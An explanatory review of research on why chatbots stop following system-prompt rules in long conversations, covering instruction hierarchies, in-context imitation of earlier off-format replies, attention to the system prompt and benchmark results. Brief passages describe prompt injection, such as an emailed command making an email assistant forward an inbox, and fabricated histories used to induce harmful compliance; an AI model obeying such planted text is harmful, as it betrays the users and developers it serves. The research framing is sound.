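# System-prompt compliance in long conversations with noisy or non-compliant context

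## System prompts, conversation history and compliance

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a chatbot's conversation with its users. It may set the length, language or tone of the replies, and the developer intends it to apply to every reply. A reply complies if it follows these instructions, whether or not it answers the question well. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. A model can follow the instructions for several replies and then stop, partly because the conversation has grown long and partly because it now contains earlier replies that broke the instructions, or documents in a different style that software added.

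### A chat as one long text

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes the conversion. Software labels each message with a role (system, user or assistant), adds control tokens to mark the boundaries, and joins everything together. It usually ends the string with the label that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If this label is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

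The model keeps no memory between replies, so the software resends the earlier messages, called the conversation history, each time. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide to the text format of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, gives an example. A user asks for 2 + 2, the model answers 4, and the user then asks about 9 / 2. The input for the second reply contains the first question, the model's own answer, the new question and the opening of a new assistant message. The software normally drops the hidden reasoning that led to the first answer but keeps the answer itself.

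Documents enter the transcript the same way. When the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, the software runs the search, appends the result as a message with the tool's label, and lets the model continue. The retrieved text stays in the transcript, so the model reads it again at the next turn unless the software removes it.

The transcript a model receives is not always a faithful record of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long for the model, favoring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know what was removed. OpenAI also lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never wrote, which allows developers to insert examples of good replies and researchers to insert bad ones.

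Still, sending the full history is the usual practice, as Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, though they doubt that models need all of it. One reason to send it is that only 36.4% of users' turns in the real conversations they analyzed were largely self-contained. A model asked to shorten the second suggestion, for example, needs to see that suggestion.

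### What developers ask for

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. One prompt tells the model to write sales emails in a neutral tone, to one prospect at a time, and to decline any other subject. Another has it play Carlos the Duck, a resident of Baltimore's Inner Harbor who may answer only in quacks and descriptions of what he is doing. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 "guardrails", which the researchers define as rules that a judge can mark as passed or failed, such as "Respond only in English" but not "be humorous".

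Developers rely on system prompts because one general model has to serve many products, and the prompt is the part they can change quickly. A broken rule is a minor flaw in some products but stops others from working. If another program reads the chatbot's output and expects an exact format, for example, a friendly opening sentence can break the product. OpenAI warns that describing a format in the prompt only influences the model, and advises developers who need a guarantee to enforce a formal grammar while the model generates its text. A grammar can guarantee valid data fields, but it can't enforce a neutral tone or keep the model in character.

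A model can easily produce a good response that breaks its instructions. In one test from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), the developer's message sets up HaikuBot, which must answer with a single haiku and nothing else, no matter what. The user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, so a response with three good poems would please the user but fail the test. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark in which current models such as GPT 6 Astra carry out delegated tasks with software tools, adds behavioral instructions to tasks that a reference model could already solve. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the model passed every check on the task and its final answer but still broke an instruction. Rules about what to say and how to format it were among those that models broke most often.

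Models also break system-prompt rules when the context is short and contains no conflicting messages. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty simple if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. The pass rates of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on other tests. Guo and Wolfe report 72% compliance with OpenAI's whole specification for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But their test conversations are short, and they list longer ones as a future addition, so a high score on their test is weak evidence of compliance late in a long conversation.

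### Instructions and examples

The system prompt is a labeled stretch of tokens near the top of the transcript, and nothing there physically protects it. Mu and colleagues point out that the model learns in training to give it precedence over later text, rather than being programmed to. This tendency competes with another that the model has also learned.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its context, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a model shown four English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fifth English word alone will supply the French without being asked to translate. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) traces this ability to the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue all sorts of text, and describes the later phases as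 an attempt to channel that flexibility into a stable assistant. The flexibility can still conflict with stable behavior in a chat, because a transcript has the same form as a list of worked examples, and the text under the assistant label is the kind of text the model has to produce next. If earlier answers broke a rule, the model may follow their example instead of the rule, as Camassa and Shiller found to varying degrees in all 13 models they tested.

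AI companies mainly handle conflicting instructions in the context with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines whose instructions prevail. Developers rank above users, and users above tool outputs. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by analogy with operating systems, which do not give every program access to everything. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it. For example, a car-sales bot may switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it may not sell a car for one dollar.

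Where do the model's own earlier replies belong? The published rankings disagree:

- Wallace and colleagues place model outputs below users and above tool outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, a benchmark built on the hierarchy, likewise put conversation history third of four, and OpenAI gives the same relative order for its gpt-oss models.
- The specification that OpenAI published in October 2025 puts assistant and tool messages together at the bottom, with no authority at all.
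- OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system, developer, user and tool, and leaves the assistant out.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because an earlier reply is not an instruction. Under OpenAI's procedure, the model gathers candidate instructions from the specification and from system, developer and user messages, then discards any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level has replaced. An earlier reply full of emoji adds no candidate instruction, so it cannot override a rule against emoji. But the reply remains in the text the model has to continue, so it still influences the next reply as an example, whatever its rank.

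OpenAI's specification states that lower-level content, including the model's own previous messages, should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. This comes close to addressing the problem, but the dangers it then lists are commands, moral appeals, clever arguments and attempts to draw the model into another persona. A model can slip into a chatty manner without reinterpreting any principle. Camassa and Shiller saw one model reason correctly about such a conflict and still produce the forbidden pattern.

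It wouldn't help either for models to ignore a conversation's tone and style altogether. When the developer has set no rule, people want the model to adapt, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults of tone and style as deliberately open to implicit steering. For example, a casual user may get a casual answer. If the system prompt fixes the tone, the same adjustment is a violation. The model therefore has to let the context shape its style in one product and resist that influence in another, and the only indication of which product it is in may be a line of text many messages back.

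### The library help desk

This hypothetical example combines the difficulties. A public library runs a help-desk chatbot with a short system prompt that requires answers of at most two plain sentences and no emoji. A visitor asks about opening hours at turn 1 and renewals at turn 2, and the chatbot answers each question in two plain sentences.

At turn 3 the visitor asks whether the printer on the second floor is working again. The software searches the library's online forum and inserts a post by an excited student, who writes that the printer is "BACK" and costs ten cents a page, invites everyone to "drop a party popper if you missed it," and ends with a row of emoji. The chatbot's reply is accurate, but it runs to five lines and uses capitals, exclamation marks and three emoji. At turns 4 to 6 the visitor asks about Sunday hours, late fees and study rooms. The software inserts nothing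 new, but the chatbot keeps writing in the student's style.

Up to turn 2, the chatbot had a clean history, meaning that every earlier reply complied and no inserted text conflicted with the rules. From turn 3 on, its context was contaminated. The fall in compliance over the six turns is an example of drift, which means any change over successive turns, whatever the cause. There are several possible causes in this case.

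Conversation length can affect compliance because each turn puts more text between the system prompt and the model's next response. This probably matters little over six short turns, but it may matter more in a help-desk chat, which can run to sixty.

The style of the inserted text is probably the cause of a failure at turn 3, since the history doesn't yet contain a bad reply to copy. The post also contains a stray instruction, the invitation to drop a party popper, which the student addressed to other students. A model might still act on it, which would be a different failure from imitating the student's tone. The two could be separated by deleting the instruction and leaving the shouting, or by rewriting the post in sober prose and leaving the instruction.

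By turn 4, the history contains an off-format turn, meaning an earlier assistant reply that breaks a rule of the system prompt. By turn 6, it contains three, along with two replies that complied. Because the forum post is also still in the history, a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the exclamation marks in the reply about study rooms come from the student or from the chatbot's own last three answers. A researcher could test this by removing the post and keeping the replies, or the reverse.

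Each reply can also affect later ones, because the reply at turn 4 becomes part of the input for turn 5. If each violation makes the next one more likely, a single bad search result can cause violations through the rest of the conversation. This is called the snowball effect. One way to test for it is to replace each bad reply with a compliant version before the next question arrives. If the later replies then return to two plain sentences, the earlier violations were contributing to the later ones.

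Contextual interference is the loss of compliance caused by what the context contains, beyond any loss caused by its length. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot complies with its system prompt in 95 of 100 chats when the history is short and clean, in 90 when it is long and clean, and in 60 when it is equally long but contaminated. Length then accounts for 5 points of the drop and interference for 30. Without the long, clean condition, the whole 35-point drop would appear to come from length.

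Nobody in the library meant any harm, unlike in the attacks that dominate research on the instruction hierarchy. In the standard example from Wallace and colleagues, a stranger emails a command to forward the whole inbox, and an email assistant obeys. This is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. Attackers also exploit models' tendency to imitate. Camassa and Shiller mention fabricated histories in which the model appears to have already complied with harmful requests. Attacks and unforced errors like the chatbot's therefore share some mechanisms, but defenses against attacks may not prevent these errors. A filter that searches retrieved text for malicious commands would correctly let the forum post through, since the post is accurate news about a printer.

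## How much compliance is lost to length alone

Few studies measure the effect of length on compliance using a history known to be free of violations. In most studies, the tested model writes its own side of the conversation, so either the length or an earlier violation could explain a later failure. Published results range from no loss of compliance over 200 turns to a loss of about half within 15.

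### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each per round. Each copy had its own system prompt. One played the user, and the other was the chatbot under test, which might be instructed to always reply in French. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored the answer. For the French instruction, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Neither the probe nor the answer was added to the conversation, so testing one round did not affect later rounds.

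The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to memorize. In 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gradually stopped following its instructions. GPT-3.5 did better, but its compliance still fell by 10%.

The tested chatbot also started to follow its partner's system prompt, which it never saw. For example, it grew more joyful when the partner was instructed to be joyful. It can only have picked this up from the partner's messages, so this is an effect of content, not length. Li and colleagues repeated the test with no system prompt for the partner and concluded that the partner's instructions did not explain the drift. But the tested chatbot's own failures to follow its prompt also stayed in the history, so the eight-round decline combines the effect of length with any effect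 of those failures.

### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Before producing each token, the model gives a weight to every token already in the context, and the weights add up to one. It does this many times in parallel, in components called attention heads. Within one head, the share of attention that goes to the system prompt is

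$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the context holds $t$ tokens.

If a model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be $|s|/t$. A 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one. In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, from the smaller Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share instead stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They explain this pattern with a geometric argument about a simplified model. In that model, the internal representation of generated text stays close to that of the text it started from, while a user's messages bring in unrelated material. Training on human feedback raised the prompt's share but did not stop the decline.

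Later work found similar declines. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) treats it as a law that, when attention is spread evenly, the prompt's share shrinks as $1/t$ because the context grows, whatever the dialogue is about. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), the speech model Step-Audio 2 mini was told to talk slowly. The instruction's share of the model's attention fell from 8.6% at the first turn to 1.7% at the second and 0.6% at the fourth, and compliance fell as well. Most of the drop in attention came between the first and second turns.

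Two quantities that fall together need not be cause and effect, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If lost attention does cause the drift, then giving the attention back should reduce it, so they devised a correction called split-softmax. It changes no weights in the model and only rescales attention while the model writes:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

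The exponent $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $k$ means a stronger correction. If the system prompt has 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to the square root of 0.04, which is 0.2, or 20%. Each system-prompt token then has five times its former weight, every other token loses about a sixth of its weight, and the weights still sum to one.

Split-softmax made Llama 2 70B more compliant, but the more strongly the researchers applied it, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. When both methods lowered the MMLU score equally, split-softmax kept the model at least as compliant as repeating the system prompt did, though repetition worked better late in the conversation.

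This is reasonable evidence that more attention to a rule helps a model follow it, but weaker evidence that compliance declines over turns because attention to the rule does. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* also tested a correction that grows with the logarithm of the context's length. In multi-turn conversations it tended to raise compliance, but no more than a constant boost of the same average strength. If the gradual loss of attention were the main problem, the growing correction should have done better than the constant one.

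### From twelve turns to fifty

Newer models comply much better at the conversation lengths where Llama 2 failed. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) introduces a test called StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation sets one lasting rule, continues with related questions that never repeat it, and then tests whether the model can do what the user asks and follow the rule in the same answer. The rules concern numbers, formats, personas, remembered facts and conditions such as a price limit on recommendations. Across seven models, the average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3, 91.9% at turn 5, 90.7% at turn 7, 91.4% at turn 10 and 90.0% at turn 12.

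One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounts for 47 of the 79 failures. It scored 64% at turn 3 and 54% at turn 12, so most of its shortfall was already present at turn 3. The other six models averaged 95.3% at turn 3 and 96.0% at turn 12, so nine more turns did not lower their average.

Zhu and Yuan then tested longer conversations with fewer scenarios. Between turns 12 and 50, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% to 82.5% in one trial, and DeepSeek v4 Flash fell from 100% to 95%. In a second trial, with six models and only rules about numbers, formats and logic, the average score was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 began and ended that trial at 91.7%. With twelve scenarios per model, one answer changes a score by about eight points, so these trials support a small average loss by turn 50 but are weak evidence about any single model.

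It is unclear whether StateTrack-Bench tests system prompts. Zhu and Yuan describe the user stating the rule, but the template in their appendix puts it in a system prompt and says that it applies to every response. Their scores are also inconsistent, with GPT-5.4-mini at 98.4% overall but averaging only 89% across the five types of rule. The flat line from turn 3 to turn 12 matters more here than the comparison between rule types, which relies on those inconsistent scores.

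*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) separates the effect of conversation length from the effect of what the user says. Seven models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints in three conditions: a single draft, six turns in which the user only said "Continue," and six turns in which the user demanded a more novel proposal or another component. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the constraints averaged 3.77 for the single draft, 3.66 after the neutral turns and 3.45 after the demanding ones.

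Even the small loss in the neutral condition may only reflect a difference between judges. One AI judge graded all the single drafts, but a stricter one graded one of the seven models in the neutral condition. Kruthof estimates that the stricter judge scores that model 0.81 points lower, which would lower the seven-model average by about 0.12. The observed difference was 0.11, so six uneventful turns probably did not reduce these models' compliance.

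*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger decline over 50 turns. The first message of each conversation stated a rule collected from real users' chats, such as "All responses must be snarky," and a simulated user then asked everyday questions. Average accuracy across eleven models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%.

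The conversation histories contained the models' own replies, so earlier violations could have contributed to this decline. Truncation may also explain some of it, because the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded a model's context, and the oldest message contained the rule. In a more informative version of the test, the user replaced the rule every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level when each new rule arrived, at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, so a long transcript evidently doesn't prevent a model from following a rule it has just received. Compliance seems to depend on how far back the rule is and what has accumulated since. After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had at the start. The rule's age alone cannot explain this, since each new rule was as recent as the first had been.

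### Knowing a rule and breaking it

A model that breaks a rule in a long chat may have lost track of it. Zhu and Yuan tested this by making two copies of the conversation history at the point of the test. In one, the user asked the next question, and a judge checked whether the answer followed the rule. In the other, the user asked the model to list its active instructions. Because the copies were separate, being asked about the rule could not remind the model to follow it.

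In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule it had just broken. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure is 27 of 32 (84.4%). In some reported cases, models acknowledged a required format and then added an unrequested preface. The gap between stating a rule and following it was clearest for rules that involve counting. At turn 50, six models restated every numerical rule correctly but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something inside the reply, which is hard to do while writing it, even when the model knows the required number.

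Kruthof found the same split with a similar side test. The models almost always reproduced the constraints when asked, yet many of their final proposals stretched or broke at least one. Under the more lenient of the two judges, the share of demanding conversations that ended this way ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. In most of those cases, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than plainly violating it.

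Asking a model to restate a rule tests whether it will disclose the rule as well as whether it can recall it. In a smaller check by Zhu and Yuan, with ten answers per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule six times but restated it only once. In one example it followed the rule and refused to disclose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro restated none of its rules in that check, although it had restated 43 of the 47 it broke in the main test. The 88.6% figure is therefore rough and errs on the low side, because a model may refuse to repeat a rule it can recall.

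These results rule out simple forgetting as the main cause, but they don't refute the attention account. A question about the rule directs the model's attention to it, so a rule that the model can find when asked may still have too little influence on its answer to a question about headphones.

### Tests with compliant histories

Two studies come closest to isolating the effect of length, because the researchers scripted the earlier replies so that all of them complied. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) introduces VerIFY, a benchmark built from 28 rules that a program can check, such as answering in three sentences, starting with the word "Indeed" or never using the letter "y." The first user message states the rule. The researchers fill the conversation with trivia questions or everyday dialogue until it reaches 10, 25 or 50 turns, and edit every assistant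 reply to follow the rule. The last question is sometimes harmless and sometimes invites the model to break the rule, such as by asking for the opposite of love when the rule forbids the word "hate."

The tests covered four older open-weight models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama 3. With compliant histories, compliance fell by about six points on average between 10 turns and 50, across the four models and two kinds of filler. The drops ranged from 0.7 to 13.6 points. With trivia as filler, Llama 3 70B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 77.5%.

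When the researchers instead edited every earlier reply to break the rule, the same model scored 58.9% at 10 turns and 16.1% at 50. The clean and edited 50-turn conversations were almost equally long, so the 61-point difference in score is due to their content. With a clean history, the model lost only six points.

The six-point loss may understate the effect of length, because the replies in a clean history also help by showing the rule in use. At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B complied with a rule that nobody had stated 59% of the time when the earlier replies followed it, against 35% when they were left unedited. Each added turn moves the rule further away but also supplies another good example, so the measured loss is the net of two opposing effects. A history of filler that neither follows nor breaks the rule would separate them better.

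Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, also used compliant histories and found a far larger drop. The user first asks for answers of at most five sentences, chats about something else while the assistant complies, and then asks a question that invites a long answer, such as one about the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In the comparison condition, the user gives the rule and a question of this kind in a single message. Average compliance across nine models was 76% with the single message and 40% in the conversations. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63%, GPT-4o-mini from 93% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 96% to 89%.

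Length alone explains little of the lost compliance. Compliance was already down to 40% in five-turn conversations, and was 38% at seven turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven. (Myung mentions a peak of 96% at ten turns, but that figure is for a different task, choosing the right tool.) Most of the loss came from moving the rule from the message containing the question to a few messages earlier.

The rule's rank may also matter. Both the limit and the later request came from the user, and under OpenAI's procedure a later message can replace an earlier one of the same rank. A model given "five sentences" and then "tell me the whole story in detail" could reasonably conclude that the user has changed their mind. That conclusion would not be reasonable if the limit were in the system prompt, so Myung's figures probably overstate the loss for system prompts.

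### Why the results disagree

At the other extreme, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found no loss. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model twelve facts or rules at the start, such as a project's codename, then sent repeated messages, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. GPT-4o still had all twelve right at turn 142, when the researchers ran out of time, and DeepSeek still had all twelve right at turn 200.

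| Study | Where the rule stands | Earlier replies sure to comply? | Turns compared | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | System prompt | No | 8 rounds | GPT-3.5 down 10% |
| Zhu and Yuan | User message or system prompt | No | 3 and 12 | 90.9% to 90.0% |
| Canaverde and colleagues | User message | No | 1 and 50 | Down 26% |
| Robinette and colleagues | User message | Yes | 10 and 50 | Down about 6 points |
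| Myung | User message | Yes | 1 and 5 to 15 | 76% to 40% |
| Ma and Liu | Start of the conversation | No, but they did | Up to 142 or 200 | None |

GPT-4o was tested in both of the studies with the most extreme results. It lost a third of its compliance within fifteen turns in Myung's test and none over 142 turns in Ma and Liu's, so the age of the model can't account for the gap. The difference in scoring can, because Ma and Liu mostly counted how many facts the model's summaries still contained, which is close to asking it to recite them. GPT-4o also often restated the facts word for word in its replies, so there was always a recent copy in the conversation. In a separate test without a long conversation, the same model still wrote only 326 words when the prompt asked for 1,000.

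Compliance over long conversations also depends on the type of rule. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models that played assigned characters became less faithful to them as the dialogue went on and more like the same model with no character assigned. Their accuracy on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, fluctuated over the same dialogues, mostly without a significant trend. A persona has to override the model's usual style in every sentence, unlike a codename, which the model only has to give when asked.

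The age of the models explains some of the remaining difference. The models that lost compliance within eight rounds date from 2023, while most of the 2026 models in StateTrack-Bench were stable for twelve turns. But the newest model is not always the most stable, as Gemini 3.1 Pro shows.

Turn counts are also a poor measure of length. VerIFY's 50-turn trivia conversations contain fewer than 5,000 tokens, which is less than ten of Ma and Liu's messages. A 50-turn help-desk conversation with a document retrieved at every turn could be many times longer than anything Robinette and colleagues tested.

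The only certain effect of length is that a rule lost to truncation can no longer guide the model's replies. Short of that, a rule many messages back competes with more text, and compliance could plausibly fall several points over fifty turns even when every earlier reply complied. Length cannot explain why a model fails at turn 3, or why compliance differs by 61 points at the end of two equally long conversations.

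The estimate for system prompts is indirect because none of these studies combines a rule in the system prompt, a long history that is certain to be clean, and a recent model. The two with the cleanest histories tested older models and put the rule in a user message, where a later request can more easily displace it. Both differences probably make the loss look larger than it would be for a current chatbot with the rule in its system prompt.

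## How earlier off-format replies override an instruction

The most direct way to measure the effect of an off-format reply is to insert one into the conversation history and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues did this with a single reply, using models from 2024. Camassa and Shiller later inserted up to fifty. Some of the models they tested stopped following an explicit instruction after one contrary reply, while one still followed it almost every time after fifty.

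### A single off-format reply

In one IHEval task, the system prompt sets a format rule, such as requiring at least three placeholders in square brackets, and the user asks a follow-up question after the assistant's first reply. In one example, the user asks for a joke about Zoe and bubbles, then asks for a sad ending instead. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write two versions of the first reply, then reviewed them by hand. One version follows the rule, and the other uses a conflicting format, such as exactly two placeholders in curly braces. A program then checked whether the tested model's second reply followed the original rule.

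These are the average scores of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B:

| Where the rule stands | What the conversation contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Only the rule and the question | 85.9 |
| System prompt | Only the question | 83.5 |
| System prompt | An earlier reply that keeps the rule | 79.6 |
| System prompt | An earlier reply that breaks it | 68.9 |
| System prompt | An earlier reply that breaks it, after the user asked for the other format | 59.5 |
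| System prompt | The same, and the user asks for the other format again | 17.7 |
| Latest user message | An earlier off-format exchange | 84.2 |

The 10.7-point drop from 79.6 to 68.9 isolates the effect of one non-compliant reply, because the two histories have the same number of messages and differ only in whether the earlier reply complied. The drop was 8.7 points for GPT-4o and 12.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet. A request for the wrong format in the user's first message lowered the score by another 9.4 points, and repeating that request in the current message lowered it by 42 more. So for these models, an earlier reply had much less influence than a direct request from the user, even though both rank below the system prompt.

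In the last row, the history still contains an off-format exchange, but the user now states the rule after it, and the score is almost the same as with no history. This shows that models do not automatically imitate an earlier reply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the usual training of chat models, which teaches them to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes a request. An off-format reply seems to reduce compliance mainly when it comes after the rule.

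The system prompt's wording also affected compliance. When it explicitly extended the rule to the whole conversation, the average score after an off-format first exchange rose from 41.0 to 55.4. A general reminder that system messages take priority over everything else did little. It raised GPT-4o's score on tasks with conflicting format rules from 50.3 to 54.6, left Llama 3.1 70B's almost unchanged and lowered Mistral Large's.

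### From one contrary turn to fifty

Camassa and Shiller tested a simpler version of this conflict in much longer conversations. Each conversation begins with a generic system prompt for a helpful assistant. The first user message contains an instruction for every answer, such as to reply only "USA," followed by a trivia question. The researchers then supply a pre-written history in which the assistant answers one question after another with "EU." The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own answer.

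The instruction is therefore in a user message, although it is labeled a system instruction in one of the paper's captions. It is unclear whether models would follow it better in a system prompt. The system prompt's higher priority should help, but the older models in IHEval did slightly worse when the rule was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

The researchers tested twelve values of N, the number of contrary turns, between 1 and 50. For every combination of model, instruction and N, they ran 35 sets of questions, the same for all 13 models. Five of the instructions called for a fixed output, either "USA" or one of four short sentences, such as "The earth is round." Another eight called for a full reply of a certain kind, such as translating each question into Russian while the history showed French, writing code in JavaScript while the history showed Python, or keeping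 to a formal academic persona while the earlier replies were casual and full of emoji. The researchers also tested each of these in reverse. Three follow-up tests brought the total to 16.

The instruction-following rate is the share of final answers that match the instruction rather than the pattern. N50 is the smallest tested N at which a model's average rate is 50% or lower. N50 is approximate because the researchers skipped many values of N. For example, an N50 of 43 means the rate was above 50% at 31 contrary turns and 50% or lower at 43.

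| Model | Fixed output: average rate | N50 | Full replies: average rate | N50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Not reached | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
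| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, the averages range from 1% to 99%. By these figures, nine of the thirteen models had fallen to 50% or below by the third contrary turn, though the number in the paper's text is seven. Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after fifty contrary turns. Camassa and Shiller say the reason is an open question and suggest that Meta's training, chat format or data might explain it.

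More capable models were not reliably more resistant. With fixed outputs, the rates did not correlate significantly with scores on IFBench or GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. With full replies, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The experiment didn't include clean histories of equal length for comparison, so length could account for some of the decline. But length can't explain a collapse after one or two turns, and even fifty trivia questions with one-word answers make a short transcript. The older models Robinette and colleagues tested also declined little over 50 turns when the earlier replies complied, so most of the decline here probably comes from interference by the off-format replies.

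### Repeated words and varied replies

Eleven of the thirteen models followed the instruction more often when it called for full replies than when it called for fixed outputs. The difference was sometimes large. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 10% with fixed outputs and 57% with full replies. Two differences might matter: with full replies, the model has to engage with the question, and the earlier replies vary in wording.

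Camassa and Shiller separated the effect of attending to the question from the effect of varied answers with follow-up tests on three models. In one test, the model had to read each question and answer with the single word "science" or "humanities," while every earlier reply was "economics." This task requires attention to the question but produces repetitive answers. In the other tests, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences on a set topic, either animals or geography, while the conversation history covered the other topic. These answers vary but don't depend on the question.

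| Test | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Unrelated facts, first direction | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Unrelated facts, second direction | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Full replies, average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from varying the wording of the replies, and having to read the question helped little. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern and did worse when the replies varied, as did Llama 3.1 70B in the main tests. Varied replies therefore help most of these models, but not all.

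This result is mildly reassuring for chatbots. Real conversations rarely consist of one repeated word, so tests with fixed outputs probably exaggerate how quickly a system prompt loses its influence. Even so, when the models had to write full replies, ten of the thirteen fell to 50% or below within 16 contrary turns, seven of them within six. One of these tests closely resembles a formal help desk that has slipped into a casual, emoji-filled style.

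### Instructions that agree with training

Models kept following the instruction for longer when it matched what they had learned to say in training. With "I love being helpful" as the instruction and "I hate being helpful" as the pattern, the average rate was 32%. Swapping the two sentences lowered it to 18%. The rate was 33% when the instruction was a true statement about the shape of the earth and 23% when it was a false one.

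These averages depend heavily on a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the agreeable or true instructions 87% of the time and the others 6%. The gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were 28 and 22 points, while seven models favored the agreeable instructions by two points or less, or not at all. Many of those seven almost never followed a fixed-output instruction, so they had little room to show a preference.

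The effect was less consistent when models had to express a like or dislike of helpfulness in a full reply. GPT-5.2 followed the agreeable instruction 48 points more often, but Kimi K2 followed it 51 points less often. Five of the thirteen models followed the disagreeable instruction more often, and the average gap was only four points. An instruction's agreement with training clearly affects some models, but these tests can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in general.

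The tests used extreme cases, since few developers ask a chatbot to say that it hates being helpful. But many ordinary rules also go against a model's habits. A chatbot that usually gives long, friendly explanations would have to suppress that habit in every reply if it were told to answer in two plain sentences. Camassa and Shiller did not test whether the effect carries over to style, but if it does, earlier violations should reduce compliance with that rule more than with a rule that asks for friendliness.

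### Reasoning and self-prediction

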